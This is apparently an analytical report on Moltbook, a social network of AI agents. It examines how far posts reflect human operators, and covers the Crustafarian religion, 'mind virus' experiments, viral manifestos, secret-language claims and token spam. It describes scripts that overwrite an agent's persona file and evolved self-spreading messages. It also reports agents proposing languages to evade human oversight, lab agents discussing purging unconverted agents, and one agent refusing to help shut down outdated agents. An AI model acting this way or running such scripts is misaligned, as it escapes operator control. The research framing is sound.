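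The correlation between owners and their agents was positive and statistically significant for 37 of the 43 features. The median correlation was 0.067, and the highest was 0.174, for capital letters. Squaring these gives the share of variation that owner and agent have in common, about 0.4% for the median feature and 3% for capital letters. The true resemblance is probably stronger, because Luo and colleagues had at most ten tweets per owner and the median agent had only two posts. They cite earlier research that found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.15 between one person's style on two platforms.

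Political views were rare. When a language model rated the politics of owners and agents on a left-right scale, the correlation between them was 0.061. Both expressed a clear position in only 29 pairs, and among those the correlation was 0.68. This suggests that agents with political views tend to share their owners' views, but 29 pairs chosen because both sides were political can't establish that for the whole site.

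The resemblance could come from any of the three kinds of influence. To check for posting by hand, Luo and colleagues removed the 2,142 agents with a timing coefficient above 1.0, and 32 of the 37 correlations remained significant. The coefficient's weaknesses also limit this test. Luo and colleagues found similar correlations among the half of agents with no public biography, and conclude that agents mostly pick up their owners' habits through everyday work for them. But an agent without a public biography can still have a detailed private persona file, and an owner who likes crypto may ask for posts about it.

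There is good evidence that agents post personal details about their owners without being asked to. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of agents revealed personal information about their owners, such as their jobs, health and finances, that was not in the agents' public descriptions. Few owners are likely to have requested this. Everyday use is therefore a fourth channel of human influence, which the operator may not notice.

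Agents also drift from their declared personas. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that their posts matched their personas only weakly, and less so the more they interacted. After receiving many upvotes on a post, agents posted more and strayed further from their personas. This fits the idea that other agents' reactions influence what an agent posts, but some votes may come from scripts, and an operator may have changed a drifting agent's instructions.

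### What can be attributed to operators

No study supports a figure for the share of Moltbook posts that people wrote or ordered. Li's 54.8% is the share of irregular posters among authors with enough posts to be labelled, and 82% of authors had too few. Of all 55,932 authors, 9.6% were labelled irregular and 2.7% regular. The labels describe the timing of posts and do not identify who chose the words.

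Some influence can be traced to the platform. Its skill file suggested three topics, including something the agent had helped its human with, and Li found that 2.5% of posts matched them. This is a low estimate, because it depends on a short list of phrases. The expression "my human" appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. Li traces it to the skill file, but OpenClaw's default instructions also refer to the owner as "your human", so agents could have picked up the expression before joining Moltbook.

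The field study shows that operators' instructions can determine how an agent writes and whether it argues. It is unknown how many operators use their instructions this way, or for what purpose, because the persona files are private. Agents only weakly resemble their owners, but this could be because many owners wrote very little or because owners invented characters unlike themselves.

The more striking posts need not have come from people. Li describes one of the earliest posts about consciousness, which connected error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, as too sophisticated for an agent without careful human composition. But current models write such things easily. In the field study, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and another on a GPT model began discussing what persists when a memory changes each time it is used. Both had the default persona, and the messages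 that woke them gave no topic. This doesn't show who wrote the earlier post, but it removes the reason for thinking that an agent couldn't have written it alone.

Operators could settle many individual cases by checking their chat histories, which contain any requests they made. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) asked operators to go through their agents' last few posts and explain whether they had changed how they guided the agents. It also had each operator pass four questions to their agent and return the answers unedited. However, people who secretly ran a campaign through their agents are the least likely to volunteer for an interview.

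## Crustafarianism, the religion reported on Moltbook

Crustafarianism is a lobster-themed religion that appeared on Moltbook on 29 January 2026, within about two days of the site's opening. Some news reports described it as the agents' joint invention. It is one of the few cases in which an operator has publicly explained what happened.

The earliest post that Li found, from 20:40 UTC that day, announced that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". The church had 64 seats, so the founder had presumably taken one. The next day an X user called rk posted the story that made the religion famous. According to the text reproduced by the news site ForkLog, rk gave an agent access to Moltbook, went to sleep and "woke up to 43 prophets". The agent had designed the faith, built a website and written the theology. Refresher's *Chatbots Have Created Their Own Religion*, relaying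 a Guardian report, adds that the agent spent the night welcoming members, discussing theology and blessing the congregation.

On its website, the Church of Molt tells much the same story in the style of scripture. A prophet called Memeothy, presumably rk's agent, receives a revelation "from the depths of a workspace folder", and autonomous agents fill all 64 seats in less than a day. The church has five tenets, including "memory is sacred", "the shell is mutable" and "context is consciousness".

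These tenets describe how an OpenClaw agent works. It keeps its memories in files, its operator can change the software around it, and in each session it has only the text it has been given. The lobster imagery also comes from the software, whose names have all played on claws or molting. Anyone inventing a religion on Moltbook, whether a person or an agent, would have found most of the material in the software.

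Fortune mentioned the religion and its "Book of Molt" among the posts that were alarming people, alongside talk of overthrowing humans. rk had claimed only that one agent came up with the tenets, and Platformer likewise credited the religion to "one person's agent". Refresher, however, wrote that the tenets came from bots communicating without human supervision.

### The operator's account

rk's story is technically plausible. Scott Alexander, in passages collected by the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki, noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of four hours, meaning that it could complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. A person could comfortably write five tenets and some mock scripture and build a small website in that time. The web address is harder to explain because registering one normally costs money, so the agent either had access to a means of payment or had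 human help.

The timing also fits "while i slept" a little awkwardly. At 20:40 UTC it was mid-afternoon in New York and evening in Paris, though already the small hours in India. The founding post gave a number of remaining seats, so at least part of the plan existed by then. Whether rk could have slept through all of this depends on where rk was, and the phrase may just be loose.

Alexander reasoned that if rk was telling the truth, the religion must be the work of "real individual AIs". That doesn't quite follow, because an operator who was asleep when an agent founded a religion could still have asked for one before going to bed, or written a persona file that made one likely. We would need rk's chat history and the agent's files to rule this out.

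Li thinks a person was behind Crustafarianism, but the evidence is weak. Li reads the founding account's irregular posting as a sign of human prompting, though an unattended agent can also post irregularly. Li also considers the founding post's absurd humour and precise numbers typical of human writing, but language models write parody easily.

Li also argues that Crustafarian content seems to have needed continuing human effort, because it fell from 0.51% before the shutdown to 0.18% after it. However, all six topics that Li traced became less common after the shutdown, even "my human", a topic that Li attributes to Moltbook's own instructions. None of this establishes whether the idea was rk's or the agent's.

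### What it took to join

The church looked like a movement largely because it had 64 prophets and a scripture, the "Great Book", to which many agents contributed. Agents added to both by downloading and running a script. According to ClaudSkills' *Church of Molt*, a copy of the joining instructions, an agent that ran the script became a prophet if seats remained and an ordinary member of the congregation if not. In Implexa's *Church of Molt*, a copy from after the seats had run out, the script also submitted the new member's first verse. Agents could set their own wording beforehand but didn't have to, so the script presumably supplied a verse for those that didn't.

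A long list of contributors to the Great Book therefore shows only that many accounts ran a script. Some agents probably wrote their own verses, but a person can run the script as easily as an agent can, and one operator could run it for several agents. The 43 prophets rk found in the morning are evidence that people or agents accepted the invitation, but not that 43 agents had considered the tenets and agreed with them.

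Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind Viruses* that the church's posts also promoted a more drastic way to join, an installation command that replaced an agent's persona file and memory with the church's own versions.

Installing the faith is different from being persuaded of it. Suppose an operator has written a persona file for a terse bookkeeping agent, and the agent reads a Crustafarian sermon on Moltbook. If the sermon persuades it, the agent may reply that memory is sacred. But it still has the bookkeeper's file, and it will start its next session without the new opinion unless it makes a note of it. If the agent installs the faith instead, the church's file replaces the bookkeeper's, and in the next session the agent speaks as a believer whether or not it found the sermon convincing. An operator who ran the command could convert an agent that had never read any of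 the theology.

Persuasion might still play a part, since an agent may need convincing before it runs the command. But if twenty agents install the same file and then praise the Claw, their agreement comes from the file. Their operators could undo it by restoring the agents' previous files.

### How far the faith spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To look for examples on Moltbook, they took 1.4 million posts from before 18 March and removed those promoting one heavily advertised token, which left 0.7 million. They narrowed these to about 35,000 by searching for phrases such as "repost this" or "modify your soul". They then used a Claude model to pick out real attempts to spread something, which left about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors. Finally, they looked for other posts that shared links, unusual names, wording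 or meaning with these.

In nearly every case, one or a handful of accounts wrote most of the posts, and activity died out soon after they stopped. The most prominent campaign asked agents to post in a forum called m/askmoltys and to copy the invitation into everything they wrote. Seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the campaign's posts. A few other agents complied, but apparently no others copied them.

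Crustafarianism was the only exception, and a modest one. One agent wrote most of the posts, but other agents contributed more than in the other campaigns and kept posting briefly after the main poster slowed down. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the religion was also well known among people by then, so operators may have sent their agents to it.

One post, headed "A Call to the 45" and presumably addressed to the prophets enrolled so far, told them to spread the "Clawspel" on Discord, Slack and their owners' social networks. It included the installation command, but agents other than the main poster wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing that command. More agents may have installed the faith without mentioning it, which a search of posts can't detect. But on Moltbook at least, the new members rarely recruited anyone.

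These findings match rk's account on the main point, that a single agent did most of the work. They contradict the idea that the religion grew from agents converting one another.

The same researchers' experiments help explain why. They used a simple evolutionary procedure to develop messages that urged an agent to do something, such as advertise a coin, and to pass the message on. An agent carrying the message met a fresh agent with OpenClaw's default persona, and the two could talk for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the conversation, leaving only the agents' files, and introduced the newly infected agent to another fresh one. The result depended heavily on which file contained the message.

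| Where the infected agent kept the message | Share of infected agents | Next agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | Next agent resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents often overlooked the message on waking or ignored it when it was in an ordinary file, but they saw it every time they woke if it was in their persona file.

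Spreading by public posts was much harder. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of Moltbook and found no message that spread by text alone. Agents distrusted what they read on social media, and unrelated posts diluted the message. The researchers had moderate success, on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, only after they added an installation script that overwrote the reader's persona file. The church's package also used such a script, which probably converted individual agents thoroughly without leading them to convert others.

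### Converts, imitators or strangers

The evidence for a wider religious movement comes from Price and colleagues, who used software to sort posts from the site's first twelve days into clusters by meaning. Several clusters were religious. Typical words in one included "holy completion", "infinite context", "eternal prompt" and "amen", while another had "robotheism", "church", "covenant" and "corrigibility", an AI safety term for an AI's willingness to accept correction. Price and colleagues describe sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes, and group all of this under Crustafarianism.

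Some of it probably doesn't belong there. Neither word list mentions claws, shells or lobsters, and "robotheism" looks like the name of a separate faith. Alexander discusses another religion on the site, Emergence, which he compares to deism and Buddhism. He found the Church of Molt closer to Catholicism, but also "more playful" and rather fake.

A single account could also produce a cluster, since as few as 15 similar posts were enough to form one. MizukiAI, the persona behind the m/askmoltys campaign, posted under the same title so often that the software split its posts into four clusters. A few busy accounts could likewise have written the posts in several religious clusters.

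Price and colleagues also counted posts containing any of 26 religious terms, such as "crustafarian", "faith" and "sacred". The share fell from 14.3% on 29 January to 3.5% on 8 February. Some of the early religious language was probably older than Crustafarianism, unless nearly all of the posts on 29 January came in the last three and a half hours of the day, after the church opened. The figure for that day may also be based on only 28 posts. Four religious posts and one about cryptocurrency would give the reported shares of 14.3% and 3.57%. If so, the true religious share could have been anywhere from about 6% to 31%. The share of comments with religious terms showed a similar fall, from 13.7% to 4.7%, so the decline is probably real.

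Agents could have arrived at religious language independently. When Papadopoulos and colleagues asked a model to write self-spreading messages, 96% of its drafts focused on consciousness or persistence. The share was still 53% after they removed most hints of those themes from the request. Other models behaved similarly. An agent that writes about sacred memory may therefore be following a common tendency of language models, and may never have encountered Crustafarianism.

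Crustafarianism probably had imitators as well. Church of Crustianity's *The Holy Scriptures of Crustianity* presents a similarly named faith, the "Ancient One True Church (Est. 2026)", whose Lord High Lobster lets others do the work and then takes the credit. It reads like a joke about Crustafarianism written by a person.

The religious accounts on Moltbook were therefore most likely a mixture of a few that had installed the church's files, some that had run a script to claim a seat or add a verse, and others that were copying a popular theme or had come to religious language by themselves. Price and colleagues make no claim about what any of these accounts believed, and their data could not support one.

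### Counting converts in Minecraft

Researchers had already tried to measure religious conversion among agents in a more controlled setting. *Project Sid* (2024), a report from the AI company Altera, describes a simulation of 500 agents in the video game Minecraft. Two hundred lived in six towns and the rest in the countryside. Twenty agents in one town were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and had instructions to convert others. The other 480 had randomly generated personalities and could talk to anyone they met.

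The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, and the religion spread to other towns as priests and converts travelled.

This is good evidence that words spread from the priests, because the researchers knew where the religion had started and could trace when each agent first heard one of the keywords. Nobody can do that reliably on Moltbook. But it is poor evidence of conversion, because an agent counts as a direct convert even if it asks "What is a Pastafarian?" or says it wants nothing to do with the Spaghetti Monster.

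The growth was steady partly because agents could move up the scale but never down. Suppose each of the 480 ordinary agents had a 1% chance of using one of the words in passing in any ten-minute period. After two hours, about 11% of them, or 55 agents, would count as converts even though none had adopted the religion, and the graph would have risen throughout. The result also comes from a single run, and there was no run without priests for comparison.

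Keyword counts on Moltbook have the same weakness, and others too. Li's search terms for Crustafarianism included "prophet" and "the claw", which could pick up a post about any prophet, and perhaps one about "the Clawdbot update" if the search matched parts of words. Even a correct match shows only that an agent has come across the subject. To show anything like belief, a researcher would need to see the agent take the same position in later sessions, when nobody has raised the subject, and act on it.

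Papadopoulos and colleagues came closer to this in their experiments with ideologies. After wiping the conversation, they asked agents indirect questions and scored the answers. One agent, asked for tips on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents, declined because its files recorded a covenant to treat other minds as having inherent worth. The position affected what the agent did, whether or not the agent believed it in a deeper sense.

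In the experiments, a message could also keep spreading after its content had faded. In some chains, agents kept infecting each other at the same rate while their scores for the original ideology fell. A call for AI rights became a vague practice of treating the next mind as real. If the slogans had stayed the same, a keyword count would have missed the change.

### Was it a faction?

The church had a name, a creed and a membership list, more than most groups on Moltbook had, but it still does badly on the four tests of a faction.

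None of these studies mapped replies among Crustafarians, so it is unknown whether they were more closely connected to each other than to outsiders. One agent wrote most of the posts, so the group seems more likely to have been one central agent with occasional visitors than a close community.

Other agents hardly opposed their shared position, since an agent that depends on its files has little reason to dispute that memory matters. Price and colleagues quote a newcomer complaining that the choice on Moltbook seemed to be to "declare yourself god" or write something real, but the newcomer was objecting to a style of posting more than to a doctrine.

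There is little sign of lasting membership either. A filled prophet seat shows only that someone once ran a script, not what the agent did afterwards. Alexander remarked that Moltbook's AIs were much better at founding things than continuing them, and the short life of the posts supports this.

Another of Papadopoulos and colleagues' laboratory experiments shows what acting together might look like. Six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread an ideology of AI supremacy. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash often began discussing how to convert or "purge" those that had not joined, and one declared another agent a "Hostile Artifact". Some of these exchanges were between agents that had started with no ideology. However, the researchers had bred the message to spread.

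There is no record of Crustafarians treating outsiders like this or voting as a bloc. The closest thing to a request for joint action was the call to the 45. Fewer than ten posts from other agents repeated the installation command on Moltbook, so most of the 45 did not repeat it there. Some may have taken the message to Discord or Slack instead, as the call suggested, but the study did not cover those platforms.

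## Manifestos and secret languages: checking the viral accounts

Crustafarianism had a website, a script for joining and an operator who explained in public how it began. Most of the other famous stories about Moltbook reached people as screenshots on X, which are easy to fake. In the days around 1 February 2026, these screenshots showed agents calling for the end of humanity, planning a language that people couldn't read, organising a union and debating whether they were conscious. Only some of these posts existed. Even for the real ones, it was unclear who had prompted them and whether other agents took them up.

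### The "Total Purge" manifesto

The most notorious post, "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", came from an agent called "evil". It had numbered articles, the first titled "The Human Plague". The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quotes its claim that humans are "made of rot and greed". The X user yeet listed the articles on 31 January and called the day's top posts "rather ominous". According to Futurism, the tech investor Bryan Johnson also shared a screenshot.

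The post was real. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found it in a public archive of the site's first nine days. Its popularity is more doubtful. We Got This Covered, citing The Sun, reported more than 111,380 upvotes from other agents, but the post's score in the archive is 190. The two figures may come from different times or from different copies of the post.

Vote totals on Moltbook were nearly meaningless. The top post in the same archive has 730,718 upvotes, although the archive contains only 27,269 agents, of which at most 10,037 were active in any 24-hour period. Another post, "The Scoreboard is Fake", described a flaw that let an agent inflate a score by sending many votes at once.

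The manifesto attracted 2,966 comments. Zhang and colleagues write that 17% of the responses treated it as a legitimate philosophical position, but they give the same figure for responses to all hostile posts, so the 17% probably isn't specific to this thread. At least some commenters objected. One, profwhiskers, replied "HUMANS LITERALLY CREATED US??" and listed human achievements such as art and music.

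Hostility to humans was rare on the site as a whole. Zhang and colleagues used keywords to count 646 anti-human posts, or 0.47% of the total, and 13,644 pro-human ones. Keyword matching doesn't distinguish jokes from sincere posts, and the researchers note that much of the anti-human content was satirical. Some of it was spam. Li found 118 identical posts that combined "No more humans" with an offer to trade upvotes.

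Li's own search gives a similar share, 0.43% of posts before the February shutdown and 0.14% after the restart. Li again takes the drop as a sign of human effort, but a joke that has been in the news for a few days tends to fade no matter who started it. When Li added five more days of data, the share after the restart fell to 0.06%. Waning interest or a growing number of other posts explains this further drop better than the restart does, because most operators who wanted to return could have done so by then.

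Agents rarely used the manifestos' language in comments. Posts made up 18% of everything Li had collected by 5 February but contained 96.6% of the anti-human content. This is fairly good evidence that the manifestos won few followers, although a short comment can agree with a post without repeating its words.

The instructions given to "evil" are unknown, and an operator could easily have ordered the post. The Daily Dot reports that one X user published screenshots showing that they had told their bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Simula had identified agents such as "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" as the site's most prolific manipulators. In the institute's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the researcher Riegler says that these agents "were instructed to have this behaviour".

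A vaguer request might have been enough to produce a manifesto. For Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, Scott Alexander searched Twitter for the prompts that people had given their agents and found four people or agents willing to talk about them. Most of the prompts were some version of "be crazy" or "go viral". The sample is tiny, but hostility to humans is an obvious subject for a model told to be provocative on a social network for AIs. Tech Brew (2026) argued that any version of Moltbook would probably have produced such a manifesto because people have written so many stories about robots taking over. Chirper's agents had already produced the hashtag #KillAllHumans in 2023.

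### A secret language and a messaging app

Reports of a secret language mixed up a new language that people couldn't read with ordinary language sent through an encrypted channel. Platformer describes a post in which an agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", after which other agents proposed an "agent-only language". Other screenshots showed agents asking for private messaging.

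Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. In a post on X quoted by 9to5Mac, Stewart said that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed a post that doesn't exist. Stewart suggested in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that people wrote or at least directed some of the viral posts.

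The third screenshot is the simplest case because no such post existed. The other two are less clear. A marketer has a motive to write such a post, but an agent that helps someone build a messaging app all day will have the app in its files and may recommend it unprompted. Alexander found a case like this, possibly one of the same two. An agent called Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, safe from "humans watching the feed", and its operator turned out to have built the app it preferred. Alexander considered this more "excessive AI loyalty" than rebellion, perhaps with some direct human control.

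The app may have had a real effect on Eudaemon_0. The agent became preoccupied with *ikhlas* and *riya*, Islamic terms for sincerity and showing off, which it seems to have picked up from an agent that reminded its owner of prayer times. It mentioned a "private conversation" with that agent. Alexander guesses that the app kept other agents' messages permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt. If so, one agent changed another's behaviour for longer than a single thread, but the change lasted because of the software, much as it did when agents installed the Crustafarian files.

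Private channels would also have been less private than the posts implied. Moltbook already had direct messages between agents, and the exposed database that Wiz found contained those messages.

Bots' requests for privacy were nothing new. Fortune (2026) compares the alarm over them to the 2017 panic about a supposed secret language between Facebook chatbots, and points out that people on Reddit constantly ask to continue conversations in private messages. A model trained on those conversations will produce the same request.

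Some posts about new languages were neither fake screenshots nor advertisements. In an October 2026 conference paper, *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Beltoft, Brach and colleagues analysed over 500 Moltbook posts proposing new languages, some meant to make communication more efficient and others to avoid human oversight. A proposal can become a working language only if at least one other agent learns it and both keep a record of it in their files so they can use it the next day.

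Li's timing method gives little evidence about who started the talk of a secret language or the anti-human posts. The first account to post anti-human content was in the mixed range, and the first to post about a secret language had too few posts to classify. Talk of a secret language fell from 0.75% to 0.48% of posts after the restart, the smallest decline among the viral topics Li traced. This would also be expected if models simply tend to produce such talk.

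### A union and a strike set for 1 March

Talk of unionising began with arguments that people had already made. The labour relations consultancy LRI describes a widely shared thread in which an agent summarised what human unions want from employers that use AI, such as bargaining before a system is introduced and openness about how algorithms make decisions. The agent then argued that AI systems have the same grievances, because nobody consults them about updates either. LRI found the post interesting regardless of who had typed it, but that doesn't help establish whether agents were organising.

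A plan for a strike was a better test. An agent called ClaudeAlliance suggested that agents strike against the companies that supply their models by switching to open-source models for 24 hours, provisionally on 1 March. When Alexander wrote about the plan in early February, two other agents had offered to join, including DialecticalBot, which was promoting Marxism for AIs. Most agents that discussed the idea were reluctant even to think of themselves as workers, and one wrote a post called "Against The Labor Frame".

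The strike would have been real evidence of joint action, because it required agents to act outside Moltbook on an agreed date. It is unknown whether any agent took part. An operator normally chooses the base model, so a striking agent would have had to change its own settings or persuade its owner. Alexander also doubted that agents able to handle tasks of about four hours could organise something a month ahead.

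Counting posts can't settle the question. Daily posts fell sharply around 1 March, when Moltbook had just changed its checklist. Someone who knew only the date might mistake the fall for a strike, but the plan was to change models, not to stop posting.

### Posts about consciousness

Consciousness was a far more common subject than rebellion, and there is less reason to suspect that people faked the posts about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes a post by an agent called Pith about being moved from one base model to another, which it found "sharper, faster". In a popular post in Chinese, an agent complained about losing memories when its context was compressed and admitted to registering a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first.

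Alexander connected a copy of Claude to the site and found that its comments were similar to those already there. Agents can therefore produce this material without anyone dictating it, though a person may still have written any particular post. The comments don't show that the agents have experiences. Alexander asks whether the agent Pith described the new model as sharper because it had read people saying so, because it could see the change in its own output, or because it felt that way.

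Several studies confirm that agents wrote a great deal about themselves. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, which covers 361,605 posts from 23 days, describes self-referential topics such as AI identity as a site-wide pattern. *When Agents Talk* sorted popular posts into 98 themes, among them debates about autonomy. The amount depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues found that 29.2% of posts used terms like "consciousness" or "autonomy", but "autonomous" is also an ordinary technical term for an agent, so the figure probably includes many posts about software.

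Li's first dataset contains 9,955 posts and comments about consciousness, of which 84.6% are posts. The subject appears in about 9% of all posts but only 0.4% of comments. Some difference is to be expected, because comments are shorter and a few accounts flooded the site with them. Still, agents evidently raised the subject in posts much more often than they discussed it with one another.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the agents that used the most identity language were also the most isolated. They divided agents into four groups by how much of this language they used, and the top group interacted with 38% fewer partners than the next group. Most agents posted little, which could explain the difference. If the researchers ranked agents by the share of their writing that used identity language, an agent whose only post was about consciousness would score 100% and would naturally have few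 partners.

Alexander suggests asking whether a post has real causes and real effects, instead of whether the agent has inner experiences. Suppose an agent writes that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site. One can check whether it has such a project and whether the project is going badly. If its operator later lets it choose between another cryptocurrency site and an online shop, one can also check whether it avoids the first. An agent that passed both checks would have something that works like a dislike, whether or not it feels anything. After Moltbook's first weekend, Alexander judged it "not too real yet" by this standard.

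### Who turned news into claims about agents

A post in which an agent speaks for all agents ("we deserve rights") can seem to represent a movement. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) measured how many agents wrote like this when news broke. They used a language model to classify posts from 19 April to 3 May 2026, well after the first wave of publicity.

To count as a strong claim, a post had to identify its author with AI agents in general and do at least two of the following: say that agents share a situation, set them apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or state what agents are owed or threatened by. "We agents all lose our memories when a company changes its rules, and we deserve a say" would count, but "We agents should read this ruling" would not, because it only identifies the author with other agents.

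| Subject of the post | Posts | Strong claims | Authors making them | Most active author's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside event | 300 | 9 (3.0%) | 6 of 83 | 33% |
| Law and regulation | 236 | 28 (11.9%) | 9 of 57 | 46% |
| Security threats | 465 | 20 (4.3%) | 12 of 75 | 25% |
| Launches and test results | 361 | 21 (5.8%) | 8 of 77 | 29% |

Strong claims were four times as common in posts about legal news as in posts about no event, so legal news seems to make agents speak as a group. But one author wrote 13 of the 28 claims. Leaving out the most active author's claims in both rows gives rates of 6.7% for legal news and 2.0% for no event. The remaining difference was no longer statistically significant once Cha and Kim allowed for the same authors appearing repeatedly.

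Of the 227 authors, 26 made any strong claim, and two of them wrote 44% of all such claims. Cha and Kim compare these authors to what sociologists call frame entrepreneurs, the few people in a movement who present events as concerning everyone in it. They also point out that a few accounts whose prompts favour such language would produce the same pattern. Other agents showed no special interest in the strong claims, which attracted no more comments than other posts on the same kind of news.

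The classification is unreliable. A second model reviewed 50 of the posts that the first had marked as strong claims and gave only 19 the same label. The true number may therefore be well below 78, and the differences between subjects are too uncertain to rely on. The concentration in a few authors is the more useful finding. It suggests that a reader who sees many posts about what "we agents" want may be reading the same few accounts.

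### What prominent observers made of it

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, which helped make the site famous. Platformer reports that the screenshots he quoted turned out to be fake. Karpathy later called the site a "dumpster fire", according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). Elon Musk saw the site as the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. Willison thought the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data, but also that the site showed how much more powerful agents had become in a few months.

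Some sceptics went too far in the other direction. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article that found "more puppetry than autonomy" on the site. In the same article, Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai says nothing happens there "without explicit human direction". Setting up an agent does require human direction, but not every post does. The heartbeat can activate an agent while its owner is asleep, and the agents in Wilson and colleagues' field study picked their own topics.

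People who thought the site important mostly accepted that much of it was staged. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quoted by Platformer, valued it as the first group of agents to combine "scale with the messiness of the real world". He predicted that agents would trade with each other, pay people to do tasks, and perhaps try to influence future models through their posts. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the conversations were "mostly performative (and some of it's faked)" but that the security failures deserved attention as a warning. Stewart, who had exposed the screenshots, still considered AI scheming a real concern.

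Alexander argued that if agents could not carry out a strike because they could handle only about four hours' work, the obstacle would not last long, since that limit was doubling every five months. The argument is reasonable, and agents have since become far more capable, but being able to finish long tasks doesn't give an agent a reason to strike or allies to strike with.

### Four checks on a viral post

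It may never be clear who typed a given post. The Network Contagion Research Institute considered authorship on Moltbook ambiguous, and the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted by AIChief, called it "close to impossible to measure". Four other checks don't require knowing who typed the post.

**Does the post exist?** Besides Stewart's example, Platformer lists a fake post in which an agent revealed its owner's credit card details, and another about a test that agents would pass by clicking 10,000 times in under a second. Anyone could have looked for these on the site before sharing them. Moltbook deleted spam in bulk, so a missing post isn't always fake, and independent archives are useful for checking.

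**Who owns the account?** This check exposed the messaging-app marketers, but it can mislead. An account called "Grok" carried a verification from the real Grok's Twitter account until a person admitted to setting it up with an exploit. Some reports did not address ownership. *Autonomous AI Agents on Moltbook Cause Security and Social Harms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, stated that over 100,000 agents had interacted "without human oversight".

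Upvotes and account totals don't show how many independent agents took part. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, showed signs of coordination, such as posting at the same times, publishing duplicate text or having similar names. One set of names had 141 numbered variants. The strike involved only three agents. Their different names and posts are some evidence that they were independent, but a single owner could still have run all three.

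An agent can write a manifesto in one visit, so a manifesto doesn't show that a group lasted. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 47.3% of forums became inactive within an hour of their creation.

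## Token promotion and comment flooding on Moltbook

Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) reported that a cryptocurrency token called MOLT rose by more than 1,800% in the 24 hours up to Saturday 31 January 2026. NDTV's *Moltbook Chaos Fuels 7,000% Surge In AI-Linked Memecoin*, citing CoinDesk, gives a much larger rise, presumably measured from an earlier price. MOLT got a further lift when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X. It is a memecoin, a token based on a joke or a trend with no business behind it. Anyone can create one, and neither DL News' *What is Moltbook?* nor The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* could establish whether Moltbook's team had created MOLT.

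MOLT's total value peaked at $93 million. It fell 75% after that weekend, and Zerion's undated price page, *Moltbook Price (MOLT)*, later listed it at about $1 million. A promoter who buys early therefore needs to attract attention quickly, so that other people are still buying when the promoter sells.

A promoter can also earn fees. A service called Clawnch let agents on Moltbook launch tokens and collect fees on every trade, including sales at a loss. According to The Defiant, it had launched over 8,600 tokens by 3 February and agents had earned more than $1.3 million. The average was about $150 per token, though a few popular tokens probably earned most of the money. An agent can receive fees without doing anything. Someone launched a token called CLAWD and directed all its trading fees to an agent belonging to the developer Austin Griffith, who said that neither he nor the agent had launched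 it.

An operator therefore had a reason to make one agent, or a hundred, post about a token even if no other agent was interested.

### What promotion looks like in a count

In Holtz's data from Moltbook's first days, one message promoted m/trump-coin, a forum for a memecoin, with the slogan "the president has arrived!" It appeared 2,050 times and a variant another 715 times, together about 2% of all posts and comments. A keyword search for politics would count every copy as a post about the president. Each copy left under a different agent's post would also add a tie to the reply network, so the coin's supporters would seem to be in touch with agents all over the site.

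Minting commands were far more common. Each is a line of code that names a protocol (MBC-20), an operation (mint), a token (CLAW, for example) and an amount. Outside developers introduced the system. A program outside Moltbook reads these posts and credits tokens to the accounts that wrote them, which the owners can then claim through a cryptocurrency wallet. Together with commands for launching tokens and registering wallets, minting commands made up 62.8% of the 2.19 million posts that *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* collected up to 29 March. On 9 February, the busiest day, the three kinds of command made up 96%.

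The forums m/mbc20 and m/mbc-20 were the second and third largest on Moltbook, with over 412,000 posts between them. Their members would look like a loyal community, since 64% of all agents that ever posted wrote only token commands. Zhang and colleagues found one CLAW command posted 2,411 times under 136 names. On a map of where accounts post, those accounts could look like a tight-knit group, as could the 14 accounts promoting Nano.

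Li and colleagues, whose data end on 4 February, classified 18% of English-language posts as being about tokens and markets. They describe an autonomous economy in which agents seek money that humans don't control. Some agents did write about wanting this, including one that said it wanted to be the first to pay its own server bills. But the theme's share was highest in m/clawnch, at 71% of posts, and agents could launch a token there by posting a command. Many of those posts were probably commands to launch tokens, which are weak evidence that agents wanted financial independence.

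Other accounts asked for money. Holtz found 1,521 copies of a message asking other agents if they "wanna make a few buck", and about 43,500 repetitions of a request to send ether or a similar currency. The larger number is a count of text fragments, so a single message that repeats itself can add hundreds to the total. Holtz could not tell whether such repetition was planned spam or the output of language models stuck in a loop.

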